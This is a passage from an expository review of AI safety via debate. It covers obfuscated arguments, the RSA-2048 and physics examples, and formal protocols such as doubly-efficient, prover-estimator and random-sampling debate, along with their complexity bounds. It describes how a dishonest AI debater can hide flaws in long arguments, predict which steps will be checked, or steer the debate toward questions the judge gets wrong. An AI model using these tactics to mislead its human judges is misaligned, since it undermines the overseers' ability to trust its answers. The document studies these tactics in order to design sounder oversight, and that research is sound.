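The OpenAI rules let debaters express what they knew about combinations of claims. The honest debater could give A a 50% chance of being true, and "A ⇒ F" a 0% chance if A is true. These probabilities correctly imply that the two claims can't both be true, but they don't show the judge which one is false. A dishonest critic could give the same probabilities for two true claims.

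Nested implications would look odd in a debate about physics, so Barnes and Christiano also gave a method that uses ordinary language. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it, and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both points the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or relying on so many useful false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to support.

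### When the argument contains several errors

More errors improve the honest debater's chances, but often the chances are still not good. Barnes and colleagues show this with a problem similar to the prime-counting debate. The debaters have to say how many numbers in a long range have some property. They can count exactly within short blocks, and they know the exact total for the whole range. For lengths in between, they usually have only an estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low.

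Suppose the total is 5,000 and the dishonest debater claims 5,008. When asked to count each half, the dishonest debater starts from the estimates, say 2,510 and 2,490. These add up to 8 less than the claimed total, so the debater adds 4 to each and presents 2,514 and 2,494 as exact counts. The honest debater knows that these figures are 8 too high in total. But the true counts of the halves could easily differ from the estimates by more than 4, so the honest debater has to guess which figure to attack.

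In the chosen half, the claimed count is on average 4 too high. After another split it is 2 too high on average, then 1, and so on. If the range contains 1,024 short blocks, the debate reaches a single block after ten splits. By then the average excess has fallen to 8/1,024, or less than one hundredth, so the dishonest debater's figure for that block is very likely to be correct.

Each random choice generally puts half of the remaining errors out of reach, so the judge usually misses all k errors in an argument if the debate takes many more than log₂ k rounds to reach a claim that the judge can check. For eight errors, log₂ k is 3. But if 512 of the 1,024 blocks contained errors, a random search would find one about half the time, and a few repeated debates would probably expose the lie.

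Barnes and Christiano concluded from this that whenever debaters can't locate flaws, we can trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. The argument must therefore be either small or robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

### A number that nobody can factor

The best-known example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, because it is the product of two large primes, but nobody has published them. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number isn't prime, and supports the test with a proof. In the proof, the debater claims that a certain lemma, or intermediate result, is true and that it guarantees the test's accuracy.

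The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two claims look about equally doubtful, and can split the range again whenever the honest debater challenges one. If the honest debater always knew which part contained a factor, it could keep narrowing the range until it found the factor.

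No publicly demonstrated method can yet factor a number of this size. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit challenge number in September 2026, and that RSA-2048 remains out of reach of conventional computers. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which systems were affected. This example would no longer work if a debater could factor such numbers, but the same strategy would work with any other search too hard for both sides.

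Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA argument would fool a careful judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. Checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than searching for enormous prime factors. If a capable opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, it is probably sound, but failing to find a factor in some huge range gives the judge almost no evidence. The judge could reject arguments that depend on a search nobody can complete. A reader of the report went further and asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof.

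In other cases, it is harder to tell a flawed argument from a sound one. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so an argument can be wrong even when experts find no mistake in it.

### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published three, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree of questions, with the honest and dishonest answers side by side. The dishonest answers to the lower questions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. Somewhere in the tree, either that implication fails or a dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one. At the early branches, nothing indicated which half contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it without examining every question.

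In the tree about the ball, a reader noticed that the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the different parts. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities, so the honest debater's knowledge of physics was no help in choosing what to challenge.

The researchers looked for features that might distinguish these arguments from honest ones. The arguments are long, depend on many steps all being true, and don't follow the reasoning by which anyone would have reached the conclusion. But honest arguments can have both features. An expert often solves a problem with shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson has no reason to accept. To persuade the judge, the expert has to justify the shortcuts or build a longer argument without them.

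Two unfinished argument trees for the honest side show how long that argument can be. One had around 30 questions when less than half of it was written. The other had more than 20, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge. Even at that length, the second tree had a weak point where the honest debater would probably have lost. To fix it, the debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

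The honest trees also required great confidence from the judge. Debaters could state probabilities, so the researchers had to prevent them from gaining by exaggerating. If the judge picked whichever answer turned out closer, a debater who called a claim 99.99% certain would win 98 times out of 100 against one who correctly said 98%. The team used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily, so that debaters expect to do best by stating their real probabilities.

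In the larger honest tree, the biggest disagreement at the bottom was between nearly 100% and 96%. Such a small gap makes the score very sensitive to the judge's doubts. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, then under a logarithmic scoring rule the honest debater scores higher only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% sure, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

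All of this rests on very little evidence. Barnes and Christiano published examples but didn't count how often obfuscated arguments won or how often judges believed them. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told "not systematically". A fresh expert might have found some of them quickly. On the other hand, people may be worse than AI models at building such arguments.

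In free-text debates, a dishonest debater gains less from obfuscated arguments because evasion and ambiguity are easier. The problem also did not appear in a later study of human debates about reading comprehension. The examples are therefore good evidence only that obfuscated arguments are possible outside mathematics.

### What limited debaters can prove

The 2018 theorem avoids the problem because its debaters have unlimited computing power. Researchers hoped that real AI debaters would represent problems compactly and unpack only the disputed parts for the judge. Nobody would then have to write out the full explanation in human terms, which might be exponentially long.

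Barnes and Christiano came to think this hope was too optimistic. They argued that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, debate can be trusted for problems in the class MA, but not for all of PSPACE. MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, writes a proof, and Arthur checks it. As in NP, the proofs are short and quick to check, but Arthur may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. MA lies inside PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is much smaller.

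Debate can still be useful if it is limited to MA, because a judge can rely on arguments far too long for a person to read, provided that the debaters can write them out and check them. But those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters, and Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. Experts can often be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson at every step.

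*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up, explains the loss in terms of computing steps. Suppose a debater solves a problem in 1,000 steps by using learned shortcuts, and justifying each shortcut to a person takes another 1,000. A complete justification then takes a million steps. Recursion seems to reduce this to 2,000, because the debater writes out its 1,000 steps, the opponent picks a suspicious one, and the debater justifies only that one.

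A dishonest debater can undo the saving in steps by inventing results for shortcuts that gave no answer. If one of those results is wrong and neither side knows which, the opponent may have to check all 1,000, which would again take a million steps. For RSA-2048, the debater could divide the possible factors into many intervals and claim that none of them contains a factor, and at most two of those claims would be false.

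The same difficulty affects iterated amplification, a related method in which a model learns to answer hard questions by splitting them into smaller questions for copies of itself. If the model can't answer some of the smaller questions, the final answer may be wrong, and a supervisor can't always tell without checking the whole tree of questions.

### Replies to the problem

The honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument looks suspicious. A reader proposed this in the discussion that followed the 2020 report and was told it was the obvious next step. Barnes gave Filan an example of when it might work. In a mechanics problem, an argument that tracks energy is usually simpler than one that tracks every force, so an expert may grow suspicious of an opponent who insists on using forces.

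But the expert's suspicion comes from having solved many problems, and the opponent can claim the opposite experience. An AI debater could in principle break its experience into claims about how well a method worked on each half of its training data, and let the opponent challenge one of them. But neither debater will remember its training data in that detail, so the side debate would become another large argument in which nobody can find the flaw. Barnes said that on an unfamiliar subject such as quantum physics, a layperson would have no idea which kinds of argument are reasonable.

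For knowledge of this kind, Barnes and Christiano considered an approach other than debate, called imitative generalisation. People, with AI help, would judge a written set of rules once, by how plausible the rules are and how well they explain the training data. Later answers could rely on those rules. In the 2021 interview, Barnes said no version yet seemed likely to work in practice.

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's text. The honest debater could find an unsupported statement and demand the passage that supports it. According to the reply, this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, which again limits debate to MA. Barnes and Christiano noted that if the whole argument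 is short enough to check, an elaborate debate may be unnecessary, because the debaters could write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate human judgement could look for errors.

Commenters on the 2024 article questioned how often anyone can build an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. That is easy with prime factors, but it might often be difficult in other cases, and a long lie might soon contradict itself. A reply described a weaker problem that occurs all the time. When someone asks for the best product or plan, a debater can offer the best it has found so far, knowing that further work would probably turn up something better. Here a judge could give each debater extra resources in turn and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't help with prime factors, because even a lot of extra searching usually reveals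 nothing about the factors until it finds them.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether the dishonest debater can do what it claims. In the factoring example, the honest debater chooses two secret primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a copy of the dishonest debater that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know which intervals contain factors, the honest debater can expose a false answer, because it knows the primes. The test works only if the copy can't tell it from a real question. Otherwise the copy can truthfully say "I don't know" while the original keeps lying in the debate.

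Such tests aren't always possible. Some puzzles ask for an input that makes a cryptographic hash function, a kind of scrambling function, produce a fixed output. Finding even one such input is hard, so the honest debater can't prepare a puzzle with a known answer. If the puzzle may specify any output, the debater can easily prepare one by picking the input first and calculating the output from it.

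A reader pointed out that the opponent's copy could answer "I don't know" to every test. Those answers should count against the opponent only if the tests are about as hard as the questions in the debate. According to the reply, nobody knew how to define this similarity in a useful way, and the researchers had already found a different protocol with better properties.

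## What complexity theory proves about hidden flaws

An obfuscated argument wins because the rules require the honest debater to name the false step, and finding it takes too much work. Theorists have tried three changes to the rules. One limits debaters to arguments short enough to check in full. Another requires the debater who made the argument to show where its opponent's doubts are mistaken. The most recent lets the honest debater challenge steps at random, and forbids arguments in which a random challenge would rarely hit the flaw. Theorists have proved that each change works under stated assumptions, but each also makes some honest arguments much harder or impossible to defend.

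The proofs all treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that gives a yes or no answer to any question without showing how it was reached. Debaters can predict the oracle's answers, while the judge gets them by asking real people. Classical theorems show how a weak computer can check the computation of a single powerful one, but they don't hold when the computation depends on a black box. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, explain that no single system can convince a fast judge of the result of every such computation. Debate avoids this limit by assuming that one of two competing systems is honest.

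### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* replaces recursion with a protocol in which Alice writes out her whole argument and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. Obfuscation fails because each step is small enough for Bob to predict what a person would say about it. He can therefore check every step, find any that is false, and win, even if Alice has unlimited computing power.

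The drawback is length, because a debater defending a computer program would have to document why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that justifying every learned shortcut to a person can make the argument far too long to write out.

Real judges also disagree with one another. Suppose a researcher wants a statistical summary of the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Raters will differ over which flaws are clear. A second version of the protocol handles this by working with probabilities:

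1. At each step, Alice states how likely a person is to answer yes. She might say that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw a yes or no with the probability Alice stated. If either debater picks at random, the other can't influence the draw.
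3. Alice continues from that answer unless Bob stops the debate to challenge her probability.
4. If Bob stops it, human raters answer the disputed question many times. Alice loses if her figure is too far from theirs.
5. If Bob never stops it, the last answer drawn decides the debate.

A correct claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a wrong claim wins at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority verdict raises accuracy to roughly 95%. Holland and colleagues found that this protocol leaves room for hidden signals.

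Small errors in Alice's probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee depends on a number K that limits their combined effect. If a different set of raters would change the probability of each answer by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ. The number of human answers needed grows with K². When a conclusion holds only if all T steps hold, K is about T, and the protocol saves no human effort. So long chains of reasoning are a problem here too, even though both debaters can check every step.

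If K is the same for long and short arguments, the number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the argument's length, but it may still be very large. Even with K = 1, the constants in the 2023 proof require about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. A tighter analysis would probably show that far fewer are enough, and the researchers' computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

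### Making the prover find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) brings back recursion but switches which debater has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, builds the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
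2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, and a random draw with that probability settles it as true or false for the moment. His later estimates can take the earlier draws into account.
4. An agreed rule combines the draws into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
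5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the judge settles the remaining claim directly.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with q subclaims, all of which must hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to guess. Now he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1/q chance of being it. These estimates fit his view that the conclusion is wrong, so Alice can't expect to gain from comparing them. She has to pursue one subclaim, probably a true one, on which Bob is off by only 1/q. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error is at most 1/q². With ten subclaims per round, it is at most one in a thousand after three rounds. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, so it is also very small.

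A code reviewer can use the same approach on a long, tangled function. Even if the reviewer can't point to a bug, they can reasonably doubt that the code works. The programmer then has to supply tests that make the doubt unreasonable.

Under the completeness guarantee, an honest Alice defending a correct claim can secure a positive payoff if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable. Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims are magnified in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's overall probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability it implies for the conclusion is off by at most ρε.

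Without stability, a dishonest Bob could reject sound arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 99 subclaims, all true. Bob claims that exactly one is false, and that each has a 1-in-99 chance of being the false one. His probability for each subclaim is off by only about one percentage point, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion. An honest Bob would say the same thing about an obfuscated argument.

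For stable arguments, the protocol prevents this by multiplying the stakes by ρ each round. Bob can divide a lie into errors that are ρ times smaller at each level, but the penalty per unit of error also grows by a factor of ρ. Eventually he has to contradict himself or have the judge evaluate his claim.

The stakes have to start very low so they can keep rising. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, Alice can earn 1/4,096 for her opening answer. The stakes in the following rounds are 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1. If both debaters are honest, Bob never makes a mistake for her to exploit, so she gets only the opening 1/4,096. In general, her guaranteed payoff at depth d is 1/ρ^(d+1).

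Soundness covers wrong claims, including unstable and obfuscated arguments for them. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to

p/ρ^(d+1) + η

where p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by doing more computation. In the example, always telling the truth earns Alice about 1/4,096 more than always lying. A single verdict in the last round can change the score by up to 1. Training would need thousands of debates to detect the difference, and far more if the late rounds are noisy.

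Bob may also have to do a lot of work. The proof's upper bound on his work grows with 1/η². If η is a tenth of 1/4,096, that factor alone is about 1.7 billion. The bound also grows with 2^(3q), a 90-digit number when q, the number of subclaims, is 99. A trained model might need much less work, but the theorem is informative only when each claim has few subclaims. This conflicts with one way of making an argument stable, which is to support each claim with many pieces of evidence.

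The theorem also doesn't show how to find this Bob. Its proof builds his estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which nobody has. The proof also fixes Alice's strategy before finding a suitable Bob, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits and the other responds. If Alice changes her strategy, Bob may need entirely different estimates, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Finally, the guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a lie may still succeed on a particular one.

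### The mistake in the first definition of stability

The paper's original definition of stability admitted arguments that a dishonest Bob could defeat. The definition considered only cases in which each of Bob's estimates stays close to the truth, however the earlier draws turn out. The main theorem required ρ = ½, so errors were supposed to halve on their way up to the conclusion. Majority votes seemed to meet this condition easily, because if 99 true claims each have an independent 10% chance of looking false, there is almost no chance that most of them will.

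But Bob doesn't have to treat the claims as independent. He can say there is a 19.8% chance that 50 of the 99 claims, chosen at random, are all false, and that otherwise all 99 are true. Each claim then has an overall probability of 90%, which is off by 10 percentage points. The conclusion's probability is only 80.2%, which is off by 19.8 points, so the error almost doubles instead of halving. Most of the time Alice can't exploit this, because Bob's largest errors appear only after an unlikely draw.

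A July 2026 correction bases the definition on the overall probability of each subclaim, however the subclaims are related. Under this definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims, so errors can't shrink as they pass from the subclaims to the conclusion. This is why the stakes have to rise so steeply and the guaranteed payoff is so small. The corrected measure equals fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to study how many queries an algorithm must make.

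### How much the result changes

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledged in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language summary of the result, that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. In a comment on the summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also called the paper's title "a bit misleading", and Irving agreed with the comment.

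Barnes had always thought of obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can protect soundness by rejecting every suspicious argument. In Barnes's view, the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from the 2020 report. Those examples depended on many steps all being right, and the stability condition excludes arguments of that kind. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who has worked with Irving, replied that most people who knew about the problem would probably see the result as significant. Both can be right, because the protocol excludes the arguments that first worried Barnes but still defines a class of arguments that honest debaters can win with. That makes it more useful than a judge who rejects every long argument.

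Barnes saw two remaining reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because the honest side usually has a compact and stable argument. The honest debaters at OpenAI might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. In the example about prime numbers, mathematicians have concepts that quickly show whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody has similar concepts for guessing which range contains a prime factor.

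Another commenter asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as when they are copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger, she can build arguments that Bob can't defend against. Bob's vague doubts are a good answer only if Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either.

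### Choosing a subclaim at random

The October 2026 protocol from Li and colleagues replaces Bob's estimates with random sampling. A wrong conclusion needs enough false subclaims to change the result. If that takes many false subclaims, Bob can find one by sampling, without knowing anything about the subject.

Fractional block sensitivity makes this precise. Take the rule that combines the subclaims and the answers that Alice gives to them. A sensitive block is any set of subclaims whose answers would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

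ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

If all 99 subclaims must hold, each is a sensitive block by itself. Each therefore needs a weight of 1, and ρ = 99. Suppose instead that a claim is true if a majority of published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. To overturn her conclusion, about a sixth of all the papers would have to be wrongly counted as support, which is a quarter of those she relies on. Equal weights on the supporting papers give a total of 4. (With exactly 99 papers, the figure is 66/17, or about 3.9.)

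The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must imply what she said about the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ for these answers. If it is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds, the judge answers the one that remains, and Alice loses if the judge disagrees with her.

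The proof that this catches lies is short. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong but the subclaims she presents do imply it. Some of her answers to the subclaims must then be wrong, and correcting all of them would change the conclusion. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, whose weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks one of the wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in every round, so the judge reaches a wrong answer with probability at least

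ρ^(−d)

Bob has to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't need to know or guess which subclaims are false, so Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both of them. Bob's method is the same whatever Alice does, and it works on every individual question. Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice however the opponent plays. This guarantee is much stronger than the one prover-estimator debate offers, and it covers the same class of stable arguments.

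### What it costs to catch one lie

A single debate may catch a lie only rarely, so the judge needs to run the debate many times. The number of runs N needed for a 95% chance of catching a lie satisfies

1 − (1 − ρ^(−d))^N ≥ 0.95

The table applies this to arguments three levels deep, with 99 subclaims under every claim and the same form of argument at each level. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom.

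| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and all 99 support the claim | 1.98 | 1 in 7.8 | 22 |
| A majority is enough, and two thirds support the claim | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| A majority is enough, and 50 of 99 support the claim | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All 99 must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

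Each run needs one answer from the human judge. For the two-thirds majority, 191 answers are enough, instead of almost a million. When all 99 subclaims must hold, random sampling takes about three times as many answers as checking every subclaim once, because Bob often picks the same ones again.

The number of runs needed to catch a lie grows quickly with depth, even for insensitive arguments. With ρ = 4, a 95% chance of catching a lie takes about 3,070 runs at a depth of 5 and 3.1 million at a depth of 10. The designers have to consider this when they set the limit on ρ, since a higher limit lets honest debaters use more kinds of argument but increases the number of runs needed to catch a lie.

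These figures assume a judge who never makes a mistake. If one loss in 191 runs is enough to convict Alice, and the judge wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of being convicted. The judge could count losses instead, but a liar may lose only 1.6% of the runs, and it would take many more than 191 runs to reliably tell that rate from 1%.

### Why no cleverer protocol does much better

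Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that the cost isn't a weakness of their particular rules. They imagined a checker made up of the judge and an honest Bob working together. The checker can read the complete tree of claims, question Alice as much as it likes and choose each query to the oracle in light of earlier answers. Suppose every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the claims at the bottom are all different questions. For any checker that makes m queries, some other possible set of human judgements would reverse the correct conclusion but change the checker's probability of accepting it by at most

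m/ρ^d

A checker that is right 95% of the time under both sets of judgements therefore needs at least 0.9ρ^d queries. For the three-level example, this means at least 58 queries when ρ = 4 and about 873,000 when ρ = 99. The random protocol uses roughly three times that many in both cases.

The case where every claim must hold shows why. If a checker looks at m of the 970,299 claims at the bottom, at least one claim has at most an m/970,299 chance of being looked at. Changing the correct answer to that claim from yes to no makes the conclusion false, but the checker will usually see exactly what it would have seen if the conclusion were true. For less sensitive arguments, the same proof changes a whole block of answers that the checker is unlikely to look at.

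*Debate is efficient with your time* proves that a judge can settle a computation of s simple logical steps by reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits, most of which identify the step that Bob says is wrong. This result is compatible with the lower bound, which concerns the work needed to find a flaw. The theorem gives debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob already knows where the mistake is and only has to tell the judge.

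### Honest arguments that are long chains

A proof with 99 necessary steps has ρ = 99 whether it is right or wrong. If the limit is 4, Bob can win by calculating ρ. A dishonest debater can therefore defeat a true conclusion without lying or claiming that any particular step is false. The rule that stops obfuscated arguments gives the dishonest side a new way to win when the best honest argument is a long chain.

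Dividing the chain differently doesn't help. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps, and Alice splits it in half in each round. Each split has two parts, so ρ = 2, well within the limit. But it takes ten rounds to reach a single step, so Bob may have only a 1-in-2¹⁰ (1-in-1,024) chance of finding a single false step. The honest debater had the same chance against Barnes and Christiano's nested implications. About 3,070 runs would be enough here, but no feasible number of runs would be enough for the argument about RSA-2048, which ends in an astronomical number of possible factors.

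If a chain is short enough, the debaters can go back to writing it out in full. A computer can check a million steps, and the human judge then has to settle only the one in dispute. But ten levels of 99 subclaims would produce about 9 × 10¹⁹ steps at the bottom level, far too many to write out. An argument of that size is practical only if ρ is small.

Alice can also look for an argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence instead of one chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the evidence by majority vote, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. This suits a program with many tests, or a scientific question with many studies. It is harder to see how it would work for other questions. For example, Pfau proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, when they can see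 the proof and the judge can't. He said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

Relying on independent evidence also creates a safety risk. When an honest argument is unstable, the protocol only fails to reward it. But the protocol can reward a wrong answer if the judge accepts a majority vote over evidence that is supposedly independent but all shares a fault. For example, ninety-nine studies based on the same faulty dataset are no stronger evidence than one. The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, so the judge has to know this some other way or settle it in another debate.

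### What the black-box assumption leaves open

The lower bound applies only if the checker has to learn about human judgement by asking one question at a time. The proof assumes that some of the judge's answers can be changed without affecting any others. Real judgements are probably more connected. Someone who accepts a rule of algebra in one line of a proof will usually accept it in the next, so one answer can help predict many others. A protocol that used these patterns might find flaws with less work.

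Some of the strongest results in complexity theory, including the theorem that a single powerful prover can prove anything in PSPACE to a fast checker, depend on inspecting the computation and rewriting it as algebra. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, because it would mean reading the "code" behind a person's opinions. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

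In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study two such assumptions, using only one AI system and no opponent. The first is that the oracle's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, which ties each answer to many others. Human opinions about physics or law don't obviously have such a pattern. The second is that the conclusion would stay the same if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. This again requires low sensitivity, so it excludes the same long chains.

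Chiesa and colleagues propose having the oracle, such as a physician or laboratory, attach a digital signature to each answer. Anyone could then confirm that the answers an AI system relies on came from the oracle, without asking it again, and a short proof could cover the whole computation. This method works even for long chains. But a person would have to give and sign every answer used in the argument, so it saves the judge's time without reducing the total human judgement needed.

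A protocol might also exploit Alice's limits, a possibility Li and colleagues mention but don't work out. The test with secret primes is one attempt to do this, but it would have to work for many more kinds of problem before it could replace the limit on sensitivity.

All these theorems also take the oracle's answers as the standard of truth. Allowing for disagreement among raters accounts for random variation in their answers, but not for questions that most people get wrong. If a debate ends on such a question, the protocol rewards the wrong side even when it works as designed.

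## Steering the debate to questions the judge gets wrong

The judge settles only one small claim at the end of a long argument. If a dishonest debater can influence which claim that is, even a judge with excellent overall judgement may decide wrongly.

A debater who can predict which parts of an argument the judge will check can lie in the other parts. A debater who can choose the subclaim on which the debate continues can pick one that is easy to defend. A debater who knows of a question that the judge reliably gets wrong can lead the debate there and win without hiding any flaw. Theorists have good defences against prediction and reasonable rules for choosing the subclaim, but much weaker answers to the judge's systematic mistakes, because they treat whatever the judge says as correct in their theorems.

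### Predicting the check

Suppose a debater writes a 1,000-step argument and the judge will check 20 of the steps. If the debater knows which 20, it can put a false step anywhere else without risk. If the judge draws the 20 at random after the debater has finished writing, the judge has a 2% chance of catching a single false step, but about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 200. Unpredictable checks therefore work well only against arguments that need many false steps.

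The debater must also commit to every step before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, a dishonest debater would wait for the draw and write the 20 sampled steps truthfully. In the random-sampling protocol from Li and colleagues, Alice must therefore answer every subclaim before Bob draws one. Cross-examination forces a similar commitment when an argument is too large to write out.

However, Alice commits to only one level at a time, so she can decide how to divide a subclaim after learning that it has been drawn. This doesn't help her if the judge is perfect, but with a fallible judge she can design each division to lead towards questions the judge gets wrong.

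The judge can be predictable if the opponent knows where the lie is. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves its main results for a judge who follows a fixed procedure that both debaters know. A dishonest debater gains nothing from knowing the procedure, because the opponent picks the step to check after the debater has written out the whole computation.

This procedure needs only a logarithmic number of queries, and no other can do much better. If an answer depends on all n bits of a question, the judge must make at least log₂ n queries, each reading one bit, because a fixed procedure with ℓ queries can involve at most 2^ℓ different places across all possible readings. For a question of a million bits, the minimum is 20. A judge who chooses queries at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still needs at least log₂ n − 3, or 17. Random checks can make up for an opponent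 who can't find the flaw, but they barely reduce the number of queries needed with an opponent who finds it.

The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models need so few queries, and how questions about human values would change that number. Software could locate the disputed step without error, but in an ordinary debate a human may need to judge the step itself.

### Who chooses the branch

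In a recursive debate, the rules must also settle who picks the next subclaim. If Alice says that all of ten statements are true, one false statement refutes her, so her critic should pick. If she says that at least one of the ten is true, one true statement proves her right, so she should pick. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses this principle in a second protocol, in which the debaters work backwards through a computation and the one who needs only a single example picks the next step. They finish at one bit of the original question, which the judge can look up. An honest debater who knows the result of every step always has a winning choice, but real debaters often lack that knowledge.

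In their cautious 2019 tests, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which disputed point to debate. An honest debater who reliably wins under this rule can win even on the point that best suits the opponent. But the rule is useful only for testing, because the organisers have to know which debater is dishonest.

Choosing between the two sides at random doesn't require that knowledge, but if a coin toss decides who picks in each round, the dishonest debater gets at least one pick in seven out of eight three-round debates. One pick may be enough to move the debate to a subject the judge misunderstands. The recursion payments that Barnes and Christiano added to prevent stalling wouldn't stop this, because a debater who knows of a question the judge will get wrong has a good reason to pay.

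In the prime-counting debate, and in the basic protocol that *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes, one debater makes an argument and the other chooses which step to examine. This works well against a false argument if the other debater can find the flaw. But when the argument is correct, the dishonest debater does the choosing and can look for a true step that the judge will reject.

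In prover-estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover chooses the subclaims. An honest prover can therefore avoid true subclaims that the judge would reject, but a dishonest prover can look for false ones that the judge would accept. The estimator's best defence is to bet on what it expects the judge to say, even when it expects the judge to be wrong.

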